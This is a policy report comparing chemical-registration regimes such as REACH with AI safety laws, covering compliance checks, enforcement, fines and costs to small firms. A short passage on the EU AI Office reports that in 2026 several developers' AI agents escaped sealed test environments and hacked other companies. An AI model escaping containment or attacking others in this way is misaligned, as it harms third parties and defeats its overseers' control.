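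In principle, the remedy is to make missing evidence count against the company. Anthropic did this voluntarily in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the company's threshold for help with weapons. Under that policy, better testing could only have allowed Anthropic to relax the safeguards or confirmed that the model needed them. Similarly, the law has required EPA since 2016 to restrict a new chemical if the agency lacks the information to judge it.

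Such a rule rewards testing only if a good result can lead to lighter restrictions. If Bergeson and Engler are right that EPA restricts nearly every new chemical regardless of the data, a company that spends $300,000 on a study may get the same restrictions as one that spends nothing.

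## Who checks what was filed

A REACH registration number shows only that a dossier is complete. ECHA judges the content, including the quality of the studies, in a later compliance check, when the company is usually already selling the chemical. ECHA checks only some dossiers, and it can't fine a company for what it finds. The AI laws divide this work differently, and New York's two enforcement offices are still hiring staff to do it.

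### How ECHA chooses dossiers

REACH lets ECHA check any dossier, but until 2020 the law required checks of only 5 percent in each tonnage band. ECHA checked a much larger share of high-volume chemicals and few of the others. *Advancing REACH* (Führ, Schenten and colleagues, 2020), a study for the German Environment Agency, reports that between 2009 and 2019 ECHA fully checked 20.5 percent of substances above 1,000 tonnes a year, 18 percent of those between 100 and 1,000 tonnes, 4 percent of those between 10 and 100, and 1 percent of those below 10.

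In April 2020, *Commission Regulation (EU) 2020/507* (2020) raised the minimum share of dossiers ECHA must check to 20 percent. It gave ECHA until the end of 2023 to reach that share for registrations of 100 tonnes or more, and until the end of 2027 for smaller ones. The Commission's reason was that a significant number of dossiers were probably non-compliant. It considered 20 percent realistic for an agency of ECHA's size, a judgment based more on staffing than on how many checks the problem required.

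ECHA has changed how it chooses which dossiers to check several times. Between 2012 and 2014 it mostly used software to look for easily spotted gaps, and then asked companies to fill them in a standard way. Führ and colleagues judge this too narrow to do much for the overall quality of dossiers. ECHA later sorted all registered substances by how much it knew and how worried it was about them, and directed its checks accordingly.

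REACH also requires ECHA to prioritize certain dossiers, including those from companies that opted out of a joint registration and filed their own data. That priority seems justified. In 2025 ECHA inspected 13 such dossiers, covering 11 substances, and found almost all of them non-compliant, according to CIRS Group's *ECHA Releases 2025 Annual Statistics on Chemical Evaluations* (2026).

Führ and colleagues propose adding some random checks. Without them, a company whose chemical raises no concern can assume that ECHA will never read its dossier. Random checks would also show how common bad dossiers are, which can't be estimated from a sample of suspicious ones.

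### From a draft decision to the missing data

A compliance check goes through these steps:

1. ECHA compares the dossier with the legal requirements. If something is missing, it has twelve months from the start of the check to draft a decision listing what the company must supply.
2. The company has 30 days to comment. It can also repair the dossier at this point, which may end the matter.
3. National authorities have 30 days to propose changes. If any of them does, a committee of member states must agree on the text unanimously. If the committee can't agree, the Commission decides.
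4. ECHA issues the final decision and sets a deadline for the data, anywhere from three months to a few years ahead, depending on the tests.
5. The company can appeal to ECHA's Board of Appeal, and the appeal suspends the decision.
6. ECHA examines what the company sends. If that is still not enough, it can issue another decision with another deadline.

Führ and colleagues cite estimates that an average check takes 461 days and that one full-time employee can complete five checks a year. Besides the scientific work, checks involve consulting with companies and member states, which takes more than a quarter of the resources. The 461 days probably cover only the time up to the decision, because the tests that follow can take longer than that alone.

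*Need for Speed* (2022), a report by the EEB, a federation of environmental groups, gives the dates of some slow cases. ECHA began checking triphenyl phosphate, a flame retardant that may disrupt hormones, in February 2011. It issued a decision in April 2012 and gave the companies two years. They appealed, and the new deadline was October 2015, more than four and a half years after the start. For homosalate, a sunscreen ingredient, ECHA began in 2017, and after an appeal the data were due in February 2024. For ethylenediamine, where there was no appeal, ECHA began in July 2013, issued a decision in October 2014 and set a deadline of October 2015.

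EEB picked these cases because they were slow. It also assumes that the average check takes five years. Its headline figure of 19 years and three months from first check to restriction includes those five years and an assumed seven for the next stage, although EEB says in a note that the two stages usually overlap. Companies appeal only about 3 percent of decisions, according to Führ and colleagues, so for most chemicals the delay comes from the procedure and the laboratory work.

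### How many dossiers fall short

In 2025 ECHA completed 214 compliance checks, 190 on whole dossiers and 24 on selected parts. The checks covered nearly 1,200 dossiers but only 196 substances, because companies that register jointly share most of their data. ECHA had completed 313 checks in 2024, according to Bergeson & Campbell's *ECHA Updates Annual Evaluation Statistics and Recommendations to Registrants on Improving Dossiers* (2025). ECHA's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) attributes some missed targets to changes in staff capacity and computer problems. The agency also issued 13,600 positive registration decisions in 2025, for new dossiers and updates together.

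The coverage looks better over a longer period. ECHA issued 1,198 decisions between 2021 and 2025, demanding 6,693 pieces of information, or between five and six per decision on average, according to ChemRadar's *ECHA Releases Five-Year Operation Report on REACH and CLP Regulations* (2026). It has now checked 34.5 percent of substances above 100 tonnes, well over the new minimum. The remaining problems ChemRadar lists include substantial non-compliance in many dossiers and a backlog in following up the decisions.

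About three in four of the dossiers ECHA has checked failed at least one requirement. Up to the end of 2017, 69 percent of 1,350 dossiers above 1,000 tonnes failed, as did 77 percent of 430 dossiers in the band below. In 2018 and 2019, about 75 percent failed. EEB puts the figure at 93 percent, but applies it in one place to all the dossiers industry submitted and in another to those ECHA checked. Only the second claim can be right, since nobody has checked all the dossiers.

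None of these figures describes the whole register, because ECHA deliberately looks for bad dossiers. A joint review by Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) and the German Environment Agency (UBA) comes closer to a general picture. It started in 2014 and eventually covered more than 3,800 dossiers, according to the BfR, all for substances registered at 100 tonnes or more a year.

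The first part covered 1,932 dossiers for existing substances above 1,000 tonnes, according to the German Environment Agency's *REACH Compliance* (2015). ECHA's *Quality observations on dossiers* (2015) reports that reviewers checked the dossiers by hand over five months, looking at seven important endpoints (properties that tests measure, such as harm to reproduction). They classed each endpoint as compliant, non-compliant, covered by a proposal for a future test, or "complex". An endpoint was complex if reviewers could not tell from a quick screening whether it complied, usually because the company had used data on a similar substance or had given reasons for skipping the test.

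About 58 percent of the dossiers were non-compliant on at least one endpoint. BMUV's *REACH Compliance*, the full report on this part, classes another 42 percent as complex, so almost none passed on every endpoint. Oertel, Maul and colleagues (2017), in *REACH Compliance*, then examined the waived tests and substitute data in the same tonnage band.

Later results look much milder, mainly because they seem to count endpoints. By 2018 the reviewers had rated 32 percent of the entries above 1,000 tonnes as non-compliant and 31 percent as compliant. Between 100 and 1,000 tonnes, they had rated 19 percent as non-compliant and 44 percent as compliant. Food Packaging Forum's *Many REACH registrations non-compliant* presents these figures as shares of chemicals, but they are almost certainly shares of endpoints, as in the 2020 results. CIRS Group's *Nearly half of REACH dossiers possibly non-compliant*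 warns that such percentages mean little for whole dossiers, since one dossier can fail on several endpoints.

The German Environment Agency's *REACH Compliance* (2020) reports that an average of 24 percent of entries were non-compliant in the last part of the review, which covered 100 to 1,000 tonnes. If a dossier has eight endpoints and each independently has a 24 percent chance of failing, the chance that all eight pass is 0.76⁸, or 11 percent. The real share of clean dossiers should be higher, because failures surely cluster in the dossiers of careless companies, but most dossiers could still have something wrong with them.

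| Review | What it covered | What the percentage counts | Fell short |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECHA, to 2017 | 1,350 dossiers above 1,000 tonnes, mostly chosen for suspected gaps | Dossiers | 69% |
| ECHA, to 2017 | 430 dossiers, 100 to 1,000 tonnes | Dossiers | 77% |
| BfR and UBA, 2015 | 1,932 dossiers above 1,000 tonnes, seven endpoints | Dossiers | About 58%, with 42% unresolved |
| BfR and UBA, 2018 | Above 1,000 tonnes | Endpoints | 32% |
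| BfR and UBA, 2020 | 500 dossiers, 100 to 1,000 tonnes, eight endpoints | Endpoints | 24% on average, from 9% to 46% |

In the 2020 results, companies did best on reproductive toxicity, where 9 percent of entries were non-compliant, and worst on ecotoxicity, at 46 percent.

Sometimes a missing study would have revealed a real danger. In 2025, after companies had sent in the data ECHA demanded, the agency referred more than 15 percent of the cases to national authorities and advised them to consider further measures against the chemical. ECHA picks chemicals it is already worried about, so the rate for an average missing study would be lower.

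These checks still rely mostly on the companies' own summaries of their studies. To find out whether a laboratory did the work properly, an auditor has to visit it. ECHA requested 12 of these audits in 2025, one because of a specific concern and 11 at random. That is very few for a register with hundreds of thousands of study records, but a laboratory still can't be sure it won't be audited.

### Shortfalls or disagreements

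The German chemical industry's association, VCI, published a detailed response to the first part of the German review (VCI 2015). The industry generally answers such findings by saying that many of the shortfalls are disagreements about method. For example, a company may submit tests of a similar molecule and argue that the results apply to its own chemical. If ECHA finds the argument weak, it records a failure, even though the company has hidden nothing and the chemical may be safe.

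Führ and colleagues name substitute data and poorly justified waivers as common reasons that dossiers fail. They also find parts of the legal text imprecise. For example, it requires a test "if the chemical safety assessment" indicates a need for one, which leaves the company to judge. The German reviewers had the same difficulty and had to set aside 42 percent of the high-tonnage dossiers as complex.

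But the disagreements can't account for all the failures. The reviewers put most disputes over method in the complex category, so the 58 percent consists largely of other failures. If companies thought ECHA was wrong on the science, one would also expect them to appeal more than 3 percent of its decisions. Führ and colleagues take the low rate as a sign that ECHA stays within its powers. The rate is weaker evidence than it looks, since an appeal costs money and a company may find it cheaper to run the test.

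EEB goes too far when it accuses industry of "systematically misleading regulators". The reviews measured whether data were missing or inadequate, which doesn't show why. A company may have meant to deceive, or it may have hired a cheap consultant who did poor work.

### ECHA checks and member states punish

ECHA cannot fine a company that ignores its decision. It notifies the member state where the company is based, and the authorities there decide what to do under national law. Penalties differ by country. In 2025 about 70 percent of companies had sent the requested data by the time ECHA followed up, and it referred the other 30 percent of cases to member states.

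Some companies respond to the threat of a visit from the national authorities. In the period that Führ and colleagues studied, about three-quarters of companies supplied the data by the deadline, and another 13 percent did so after national authorities stepped in. ECHA used to send member states an informal statement when a company had not complied. Companies challenged this practice in court and won, and ECHA has since had to use more formal decisions.

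A company that supplies missing data after a check usually faces no further consequence. Führ and colleagues point out that it has put off paying for the study and kept its right to sell, while its honest competitors paid at the start. Suppose the study costs $300,000 and ECHA checks 20 percent of dossiers. A company that waits for ECHA to ask has an expected cost of $60,000, due years later, unless it also risks a fine or the loss of its registration.

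Whether ECHA can take a registration away is disputed. EEB says ECHA can't do this until a national authority has acted or the EU has restricted the chemical. Führ and colleagues argue that the general principles of EU administrative law already allow ECHA to withdraw a registration for bad data, although REACH doesn't mention it. They would like legislators to write this power into REACH to remove the doubt. The REACH revision that the Commission dropped in April 2026 would have added it.

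ECHA issued 206 decisions to invalidate or revoke a registration in 2025. As reasons, its annual report mentions companies closing, companies no longer making the substance, and EU sanctions, but not inadequate data. So for now, a company with a poor dossier is unlikely to lose its registration number.

### The EU's AI Office

The AI Act puts checking and punishment of general-purpose models in the same hands. Developers of these models have had duties since August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now:

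- demand a developer's technical documentation and ask further questions
- test a model, or appoint independent experts to test it, through the developer's interface or with access to the source code
- order the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model
- propose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher

A developer that refuses access or gives misleading answers risks the same fine. ECHA can't enter a factory or fine a company for a false summary, and under its ordinary procedures it relies on companies to run the tests.

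The AI Act doesn't say how many models the AI Office must check, or how soon, whereas ECHA has a quota that outsiders can hold it to. The AI Office could in principle check every model above the systemic-risk threshold, since fairly few developers make them, but it would not break the law by checking none. It may test a model only if the documents are insufficient or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists.

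These powers may not cover incidents that happen while a model is being tested before release. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) mentions several cases in 2026 in which developers' AI agents broke out of supposedly sealed test environments and hacked other companies. The AI Act exempts research and testing on a model before it goes on the market, so a developer could argue that an escape during such testing is outside the AI Office's authority. That argument is much weaker if the model, or an earlier version built from the same pretraining run, was already on the market.

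### California and the problem of checking a company's own rules

California lets developers, which have most of the expertise, design their own safety practices, and gives government bodies a role in verifying the developers' claims. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) call this approach "trust but verify" in a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report of the same name. They say California still needs to strengthen the network of people and organisations that can verify these claims.

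A dispute in February 2026 showed how hard that can be. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity risk as high. The group said that OpenAI's published framework required extra safeguards for such a model, in case it acted against its developer's intentions, and that OpenAI had released it without them.

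OpenAI replied that the framework called for those safeguards only if a model combined high cybersecurity risk with the ability to work on its own for long periods, which it did not think this model had. It conceded that the wording was ambiguous and said it was confident it had complied with the law.

This is again a disagreement about what a rule requires, but in California the company wrote the rule and gave its own reading of it. Under REACH, EU legislators wrote the requirements, ECHA applies them, and a company that disagrees can go to the Board of Appeal. Only the attorney general can bring a case in California, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, so the Midas Project could not ask a court which reading was right. A developer that might have to defend its framework in court also has a reason to make the next version vaguer, which would leave less to check.

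### New York's two offices

New York splits the work between the state's attorney general and DIGIT, a new office in the Department of Financial Services. DIGIT runs the register, receives incident reports and can fine developers over their disclosure statements and the fees they owe. The attorney general can sue a large frontier developer that fails to submit a required report, or that makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about whether it follows its own framework.

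Neither office has had much time to prepare for enforcement, which starts on 1 January 2027. Governor Hochul announced DIGIT's first full-time hire on 21 September 2026, according to Spangler. Marc Gilman, a former head of compliance at an AI security company, will be deputy director. DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November. A week later the attorney general, Letitia James, announced a unit to pursue violations of AI safety laws, named its leader and said hiring was under way, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

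At five checks per employee a year, ECHA needs about 38 people just for the 190 full checks it completed in 2025. New York has far fewer companies to deal with and could confirm that a form contains an address without a large staff, but it would need one to judge a safety framework of dozens of pages and the evaluations behind it.

Some of that expertise may come from a new research centre at Binghamton University. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that the centre, which has $55 million in donations and public capital funding, will evaluate advanced AI systems independently and help DIGIT review the frameworks. The attorney general's office has also drawn attention to an online portal where technology workers can report dangerous or illegal AI development. This portal could be the most useful tool for detecting misleading statements, because an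 employee may know about a test result that isn't in any filing.

### Illinois's audits

Illinois will leave the regular checking to private auditors. From 2028, every large frontier developer there must have a yearly audit by an independent third party. In principle, this gives much better coverage than REACH, under which ECHA may never read a given dossier.

Chip Dispatch describes the audits of AI developers as compliance audits, which check whether a developer has followed its own framework. Passing one doesn't show that the framework is any good, just as a laboratory can follow its study plan exactly and still run the wrong study. The audit should be better at catching a developer that promised a test and didn't run it.

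Auditors may also lack independence if the developer chooses and pays them, as companies do with their financial auditors, because they have an interest in being hired again. The chemical industry had a similar problem with Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, an outside firm that invented toxicity results. The remedy included government inspections, so the system of private checks still needed public oversight.

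### China's action against unfiled services

Chinese officials test a generative AI service themselves before they accept its filing, and they also act against services that never filed. In April 2025 the Cyberspace Administration began a campaign against the misuse of AI, with unfiled products among its first targets. In June it reported that it had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products, including apps, mini-programs that run inside other apps, and agents. It also reported removing more than 960,000 pieces of content and acting against about 3,700 accounts.

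The count of 3,500 suggests that the regulator actively looks for unfiled services on a large scale, but it doesn't show how many developers had skipped the filing, because it also includes other offences, such as offering apps that undress people in photographs. Finding an unfiled chatbot is easier than finding an unregistered chemical. An official can open the app, look for the filing number and compare it with the public list, whereas an inspector may need a laboratory to identify what is in a drum.

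### How large the fines are

A large frontier developer that operates in New York without a disclosure statement owes $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. For a company with $500 million in revenue, about the smallest the duty covers, the yearly total is 0.07 percent of revenue. The attorney general's fines are larger, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. All of these are fixed sums, so they take a smaller share of a larger company's revenue, whereas the EU's fine grows with turnover.

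| Maximum penalty | Company with $500 million in revenue | Company with $20 billion in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| New York, a year without a disclosure statement | $365,000 (0.07%) | $365,000 (0.002%) |
| New York, first violation | $1 million (0.2%) | $1 million (0.005%) |
| New York, later violation | $3 million (0.6%) | $3 million (0.015%) |
| EU | €15 million (about 3%) | $600 million (3%) |

The company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $3 million, New York's highest fine for a single violation, roughly every 80 minutes. It would presumably still take the penalties seriously, even if it could treat the fine alone as a small business expense, because a lawsuit also brings bad publicity and forces a company to hand over internal documents, and each further violation can cost another $3 million. The EU's maximum fine for the same company is 200 times that $3 million.

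The maximum fine is a poor guide to what a company will actually pay. REACH leaves fines to the member states, and EEB reports that few firms have ever paid one, or lost access to the market, over misleading hazard data. An agency that can impose huge fines but seldom does may deter companies less than an agency that reliably imposes modest ones. The AI Office has had its powers for only four months and New York's have not yet begun, so neither has an enforcement record yet.

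### Checking at the speed of releases

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025 and Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, 73 days later. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February too, and GPT-5.4 a month later. If a regulator had started checking Opus 4.6 on its release day and taken 461 days, ECHA's average, it would finish in May 2027. At one release every 73 days, Anthropic would have released six newer models by then. Even Illinois's yearly audit would happen only once every five releases.

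Part of the delay in chemicals comes from animal testing and has no counterpart in AI. A 90-day rat study usually takes a year or more once planning, dissection and reporting are included, while testers can run most AI evaluations in days or weeks. The legal steps are harder to shorten, because a developer accused of breaking the rules will want to see the evidence, answer it and appeal, just as a chemical company does. Those steps took up much of the time in the triphenyl phosphate case.

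A check of a chemical is still useful when it comes late. Even if the data on homosalate came in seven years after ECHA opened the file, they described the same molecule that people had been putting on their skin. Once a developer has withdrawn a model, a late finding can support a fine or expose a bad testing method, but it can't protect anyone from that model. Models with public weights are an exception, because people can keep running their copies for years after the developer withdraws them.

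## Effects on established firms and newcomers

A registration law can favour established businesses by applying looser rules to products already on sale than to new ones. It can also favour large companies over small ones, because a registration file costs about as much to prepare for ten tonnes of sales as for fifty. These problems need different remedies, since a deadline for registering old products ends their advantage but doesn't help a small firm that can't afford the file.

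### Old chemicals and new ones

TSCA is usually said to have grandfathered about 62,000 chemicals. Their makers could keep selling them without a review, while a company with a new chemical had to notify EPA and wait. For a manufacturer choosing between an old solvent and a new, perhaps safer one, the notice added cost and delay to the new one.

Stavins (2006), in *Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation*, argues that rules that are stricter for new products and equipment than for old ones slow replacement, and can leave pollution higher than a uniform rule would. The better measurements come from power stations. Nelson, Tietenberg and Donihue (1993), in *Differential Environmental Regulation*, studied 44 American electric utilities and found that stricter rules for new plants had led them to keep old equipment longer, but found no statistically significant rise in emissions as a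 result.

For chemicals, the evidence comes mostly from comparing legal systems. Under the EU's old testing rule for new substances, companies marketed about 2,700 of them in almost 20 years, roughly 140 a year. The US EPA, which required no new tests, used to decide on more than 700 new-chemical notices a year. The American figure includes chemicals that companies never went on to make, so the true gap is smaller. Still, the gap is consistent with the idea that requiring tests only for new chemicals discourages companies from inventing them.

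REACH put old and new substances under the same rules, which allows a rough before-and-after comparison. The European Commission's *Commission General Report on the operation of REACH* (2018) counts 1,745 registrations of new substances by March 2017. That is about 195 a year, compared with 140 a year before REACH, even though the registration threshold had risen from 10 kilograms to a tonne. Some of the 1,745 may be old substances that companies registered late, and ECHA warns that the figures from before and after REACH are hard to compare. ECHA sees no sign that REACH slowed the flow of new substances.

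### Deadlines for old chemicals

REACH let companies keep selling existing substances while they prepared their dossiers, if they had told ECHA in advance that they intended to register. The deadline was November 2010 for the substances with the largest volumes and some of the most hazardous ones, May 2013 for substances between 100 and 1,000 tonnes a year, and May 2018 for those between 1 and 100 tonnes a year.

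The maker of an old low-volume chemical could therefore sell it without a dossier for about ten years, while a competitor needed a dossier to sell a new one. This long head start ended on a date set in the law, whereas TSCA's exemption had no end date. The staggered deadlines also required the biggest producers, which had the most staff, to register first.

Registration deadlines tend to be postponed, which benefits companies that haven't started the work. Britain set up its own version of REACH after leaving the EU, with deadlines in October 2026, 2028 and 2030. Ranger (2026), in *EU REACH regulation*, reports that the government has confirmed plans to move them to 2029, 2030 and 2031.

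### Models already on the market

The EU AI Act also gives developers until 2 August 2027 to bring general-purpose models into compliance if those models were on the EU market before 2 August 2025. Newer models must comply from release. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer need not retrain an older model, or reconstruct information about its training data that it no longer has, if it discloses and justifies the gap.

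The treatment of high-risk systems is closer to TSCA's. A system already on the market when the rules begin to apply in December 2027 is exempt from most of them unless its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must eventually comply.

Developers replace models that run on their own computers so quickly that few of those from before August 2025 will still be in wide use when the deadline arrives two years later. However, the guidelines treat all versions built from one pretraining run as the same model, so a developer could argue that a version released in 2026 is still an old model. If the Commission accepted that argument, developers would have a reason to keep extending old pretraining runs, much as the utilities kept their old boilers.

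Models with public weights remain available after newer ones come out. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024 and reported that its training took 3.8 × 10^25 operations, nearly four times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Meta must complete the required paperwork by August 2027. If that work revealed a serious danger, Meta could stop offering the download and the AI Office could order a recall, but neither step would delete the copies on other people's computers.

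A ban works better on an old chemical than on an old open model. PFAS stay in the soil for decades after a ban, but nobody can make more of them without a chemical plant, whereas anyone who has a model's weights can copy them at almost no cost. For open models, a duty that applies before release is therefore far more effective than a deadline afterwards. A strict rule for old open models would also hurt newcomers, since many small firms build their products on them.

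### What registration cost

The most detailed figures on REACH come from a consultants' study, the European Commission's *Monitoring the Impacts of REACH on Innovation, Competitiveness and SMEs* (2015), which surveyed companies by telephone and online about the 2013 deadline. The costs below are for one company registering one substance, and include fees, data, consultants and staff time. "Smaller firms" are small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), which in EU law have fewer than 250 employees and limited turnover or assets.

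| Tonnes a year | Smaller firms, average | Smaller firms, median | Large firms, average | Large firms, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | €40,309 | €20,000 | €32,825 | €19,333 |
| 10 to 100 | €73,250 | €45,000 | €69,839 | €50,000 |
| 100 to 1,000 | €63,723 | €50,000 | €88,603 | €50,000 |
| Above 1,000 | €86,733 | €80,000 | €80,619 | €61,943 |

The 2013 exercise cost companies an estimated €459 million in total. The median smaller firm spent €122,500 on all its substances and the median large firm €300,000, while one large firm spent €100 million. According to the study, the total could be far from the true figure because only 15 percent of the companies in the online survey gave enough detail.

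The European Commission's 2018 review states that smaller firms paid 5 to 25 percent more per substance than large ones. The averages support this in three of the four tonnage bands. In the other band, 100 to 1,000 tonnes, which supplied about half of the answers, smaller firms paid 28 percent less. Smaller firms paid the most extra in the 1 to 10 tonne band, but that average comes from only five smaller firms, and the medians are almost the same. A small company therefore probably does not pay much more than a large one for the same file, but the cost is a greater burden because its sales are much lower.

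The study also compared the costs for a substance between 100 and 1,000 tonnes with the forecast the Commission made before REACH. These figures combine the spending of all the substance's registrants.

| Cost per substance | Forecast | Survey estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and information | €135,036 | €33,922 |
| Preparing and agreeing the registration | €38,487 | €82,915 |
| Safety data sheets | €19,844 | €36,358 |
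| Total | €193,367 | €153,195 |

The Commission had expected 70 percent of companies' spending on REACH to go on tests and data, but the actual share was 22 percent. Companies spent more than expected on writing dossiers and negotiating with each other. Testing may have cost less because companies already had more data than anyone had assumed, or because they left out required studies. The consultants found evidence only for the second explanation, in the German review of dossiers. If they are right, the cost of REACH has been low partly because companies have not yet paid for those studies.

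### One chemical, two producers

Suppose two companies sell the same chemical at €5 a kilogram. One makes 2 tonnes a year and the other 2,000. Each pays the median registration cost for a company of its size and tonnage band, and spreads it over ten years of production.

| | Small producer | Large producer |
|---|---|---|
| Output over ten years | 20 tonnes | 20,000 tonnes |
| Sales over ten years | €100,000 | €100 million |
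| Registration cost | €20,000 | €61,943 |
| Cost per tonne | €1,000 | €3.10 |
| Share of sales | 20% | 0.06% |

The small producer pays more than 300 times as much per tonne as the large one, even though REACH requires much less data from it. If there were no tonnage bands and the small producer had to pay the large one's €61,943, registration would cost it 62 percent of its sales.

Price matters as much as volume. If the chemical sold for €100 a kilogram, registration would cost the small producer 1 percent of its sales, and it would probably register with little objection. The burden falls hardest on products that are cheap and made in small amounts. This matches the consultants' finding, based on what companies told them, that the substances withdrawn for economic reasons were mainly low-volume speciality chemicals with thin margins.

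The jump in cost from one band to the next can also discourage growth. A smaller firm that expands from 9 tonnes to 11 moves from a median cost of €20,000 to one of €45,000. At a selling price of €5 a kilogram, the extra €25,000 is nearly half of a year's sales. In the telephone survey, 9 percent of companies said they had responded to the costs by changing production to fit a lower band or avoid registration.

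### Fee reductions and withdrawals

ECHA charges smaller companies less. H2Compliance's *EU REACH REGISTRATION* lists the original discounts on a joint registration as 30 percent for medium-sized firms, 60 percent for small ones and 90 percent for the smallest. The Commission increased the discounts in 2013. A fee regulation in October 2025 raised the standard fees by 19.5 percent for companies without verified SME status, according to Ricardo's *REACH registration fee increases* (2025). Verification matters because companies can save money by understating their size. ECHA raised this concern in 2012 and asked registrants to check their size.

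Fee discounts can lower the cost of registration only by a limited amount. In the band from 100 to 1,000 tonnes, fees made up about 11 percent of a smaller firm's costs, so abolishing them would reduce the cost of a €50,000 registration to about €44,500.

Of 123 firms in the telephone survey, 48 percent paid the cost of registering without changing anything, 13 percent raised prices, and 14 percent dropped products that were no longer profitable. Another 8 percent decided not to register a substance because of its hazards, an outcome the law was arguably meant to produce.

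In the online survey, 31 percent of firms reported that a substance they used or sold had disappeared because of the 2013 deadline. This is the share of firms affected, not the number of substances lost, and manufacturers routinely discontinue products. ECHA's figures are ambiguous too. Companies had announced plans to register 3,103 substances but had not registered 933 of them by the deadline. However, they had also registered 828 substances that nobody had announced.

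### Buying data from a competitor

Companies that make or import the same substance must register it together, chiefly to avoid repeating animal tests. The usual course is this:

1. The companies find each other in a forum for that substance and check that their products really are the same.
2. One agrees to be the lead registrant. Often the most active companies also sign a contract and form a consortium.
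3. They work out which studies exist, who owns them and what they are worth, and plan any that are missing.
4. The lead registrant submits the joint dossier.
5. Each of the others buys a "letter of access", which is the right to rely on the shared data, and files a short dossier of its own.

A newcomer has to buy data from companies it intends to compete with. REACH requires the firms to share costs in a "fair, transparent and non-discriminatory way". According to the European Commission's 2015 study, many firms take this to mean that everyone may join and the same formula applies to all. They usually don't discuss whether a small company can afford its share.

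A made-up case shows how a lead registrant can profit. It spends €200,000 on studies, expects four other companies to join, and prices the letter of access at €40,000, a fifth of the cost. If only those four buy, all five companies pay an equal share. If six more buy at the same price over the next few years, the lead registrant receives €400,000 in total, €200,000 more than it spent. An equal split among all eleven companies would have been about €18,000 each. The latecomers are likely to be small companies, because the last registration deadline was for low tonnages.

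Since January 2016, an EU regulation has required companies that share data for chemical registration to itemise the cost of each study, list administrative costs separately, and include a way to refund earlier buyers when new ones join. Two older rules also help newcomers. If negotiations over data fail, ECHA can let a newcomer use the data, and the owner can then claim a share of the cost. Twelve years after a company submits a study summary, others may use it to register without paying, so much of the data submitted for the 2010 deadline became free in 2022.

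The survey suggests that overcharging was a common complaint. Of 27 national authorities, 22 said companies had complained to them that forum members wanted too much money for data. Only 9 of 26 industry associations said the same. Companies may prefer to complain to a public authority, since an association may also represent the firm they are complaining about. Thirty-one percent of smaller firms and 14 percent of large firms said that joining a consortium had brought no particular benefit but was the only way to take an active part in preparing the dossier.

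However, leading a registration can't usually have been very lucrative. When the consultants asked 97 companies how many joint registrations they expected to lead in 2018, 60 answered none. The lead registrant has to do considerable work without being sure that enough companies will buy a letter of access. A markup on the letter may sometimes compensate for that risk, but a buyer who can't see the accounts can't tell whether it does.

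### Innovation, trade and concentration

In surveys reported in the European Commission's 2018 review, 35 percent of companies said REACH had reduced their capacity to innovate, and 11 percent said it had increased it. Nearly a third had moved research staff to compliance work, temporarily or permanently, but 23 percent had launched a product or service using what they learned while registering. About half saw no effect on time to market, close to 20 percent reported a delay of up to six months, and 15 percent reported a longer delay.

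These survey answers are opinions, and companies that resent a law may exaggerate its harm. The survey is also biased toward understating the harm, because a firm that REACH had driven out of business would not have answered it.

REACH's effect on trade appears to be tiny. The loss from registration costs was estimated in one model at 0.01 percent of the EU's chemical exports, though the modellers had trouble establishing what would have happened without REACH. The cost of bringing a new chemical to market in the EU was in the middle of the range when compared with South Korea, China, the United States, Canada and Japan.

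Evidence on concentration is more indirect. Before REACH, the Commission expected some concentration as companies trimmed their product ranges. The consultants recorded fears that costs would force small firms out or stop new ones from entering. Those fears are plausible given the cost calculations for 2 tonnes and 2,000 tonnes. The consultants also found that some small firms may have gained because customers switched from foreign suppliers to European ones that had registered.

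### Why the Commission left REACH alone

The European Commission announced a revision of REACH in October 2020. The changes it considered included requiring registration of polymers, requiring more data on low-tonnage substances, and allowing ECHA to revoke bad registrations. It postponed the proposal several times. On 26 September 2025 the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which reviews the quality of the Commission's impact assessments, rejected the first version, according to National Law Review. Weizman (2026) reported in *Brussels prepares closed-door rewrite of EU chemical rules* that by March 2026 the Commission's priorities had moved from the environment to industrial competitiveness.

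In April 2026, the environment commissioner, Jessika Roswall, announced that there would be no new proposal. She said that reopening the law would not help when industry needs "certainty and predictability". The Commission would instead simplify REACH by amending its technical annexes, a procedure in which national officials vote on the Commission's drafts and Parliament doesn't help write them. Lorusso wrote on 1 September in *Is the Mixture Assessment Factor Still on the REACH Agenda?* (2026) that it was still unclear which amendments the Commission would pursue. One candidate is an extra safety margin to account for people's exposure to many chemicals at once.

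The economic case rests on the industry's importance and weak position. According to the European Commission's *A European Chemicals Industry Action Plan* (2025), chemicals is the EU's fourth largest manufacturing industry and contributes to more than 96 percent of manufactured goods. VCI, the German industry association, welcomed the decision and asked for less bureaucracy, noting that REACH was already among the strictest chemical laws in the world. Opponents blamed lobbying. Food Packaging Forum's *REACH reform suspended* (2026) cites the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, which counted 93 meetings between the Commission and industry, against 14 with civil society. The count shows that industry had more access, but not that its arguments decided the matter.

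There is little evidence that registration has badly damaged European industry, whose share of the world market was already falling in the decade before REACH. The European Commission's review identified energy and raw materials as the industry's main disadvantage against the United States and the Middle East, and labour, capital and other fixed costs as its main disadvantage against China. But these findings concern only existing duties. The revision would have added new ones while the industry was struggling for other reasons, so past costs don't show whether it could have afforded them.

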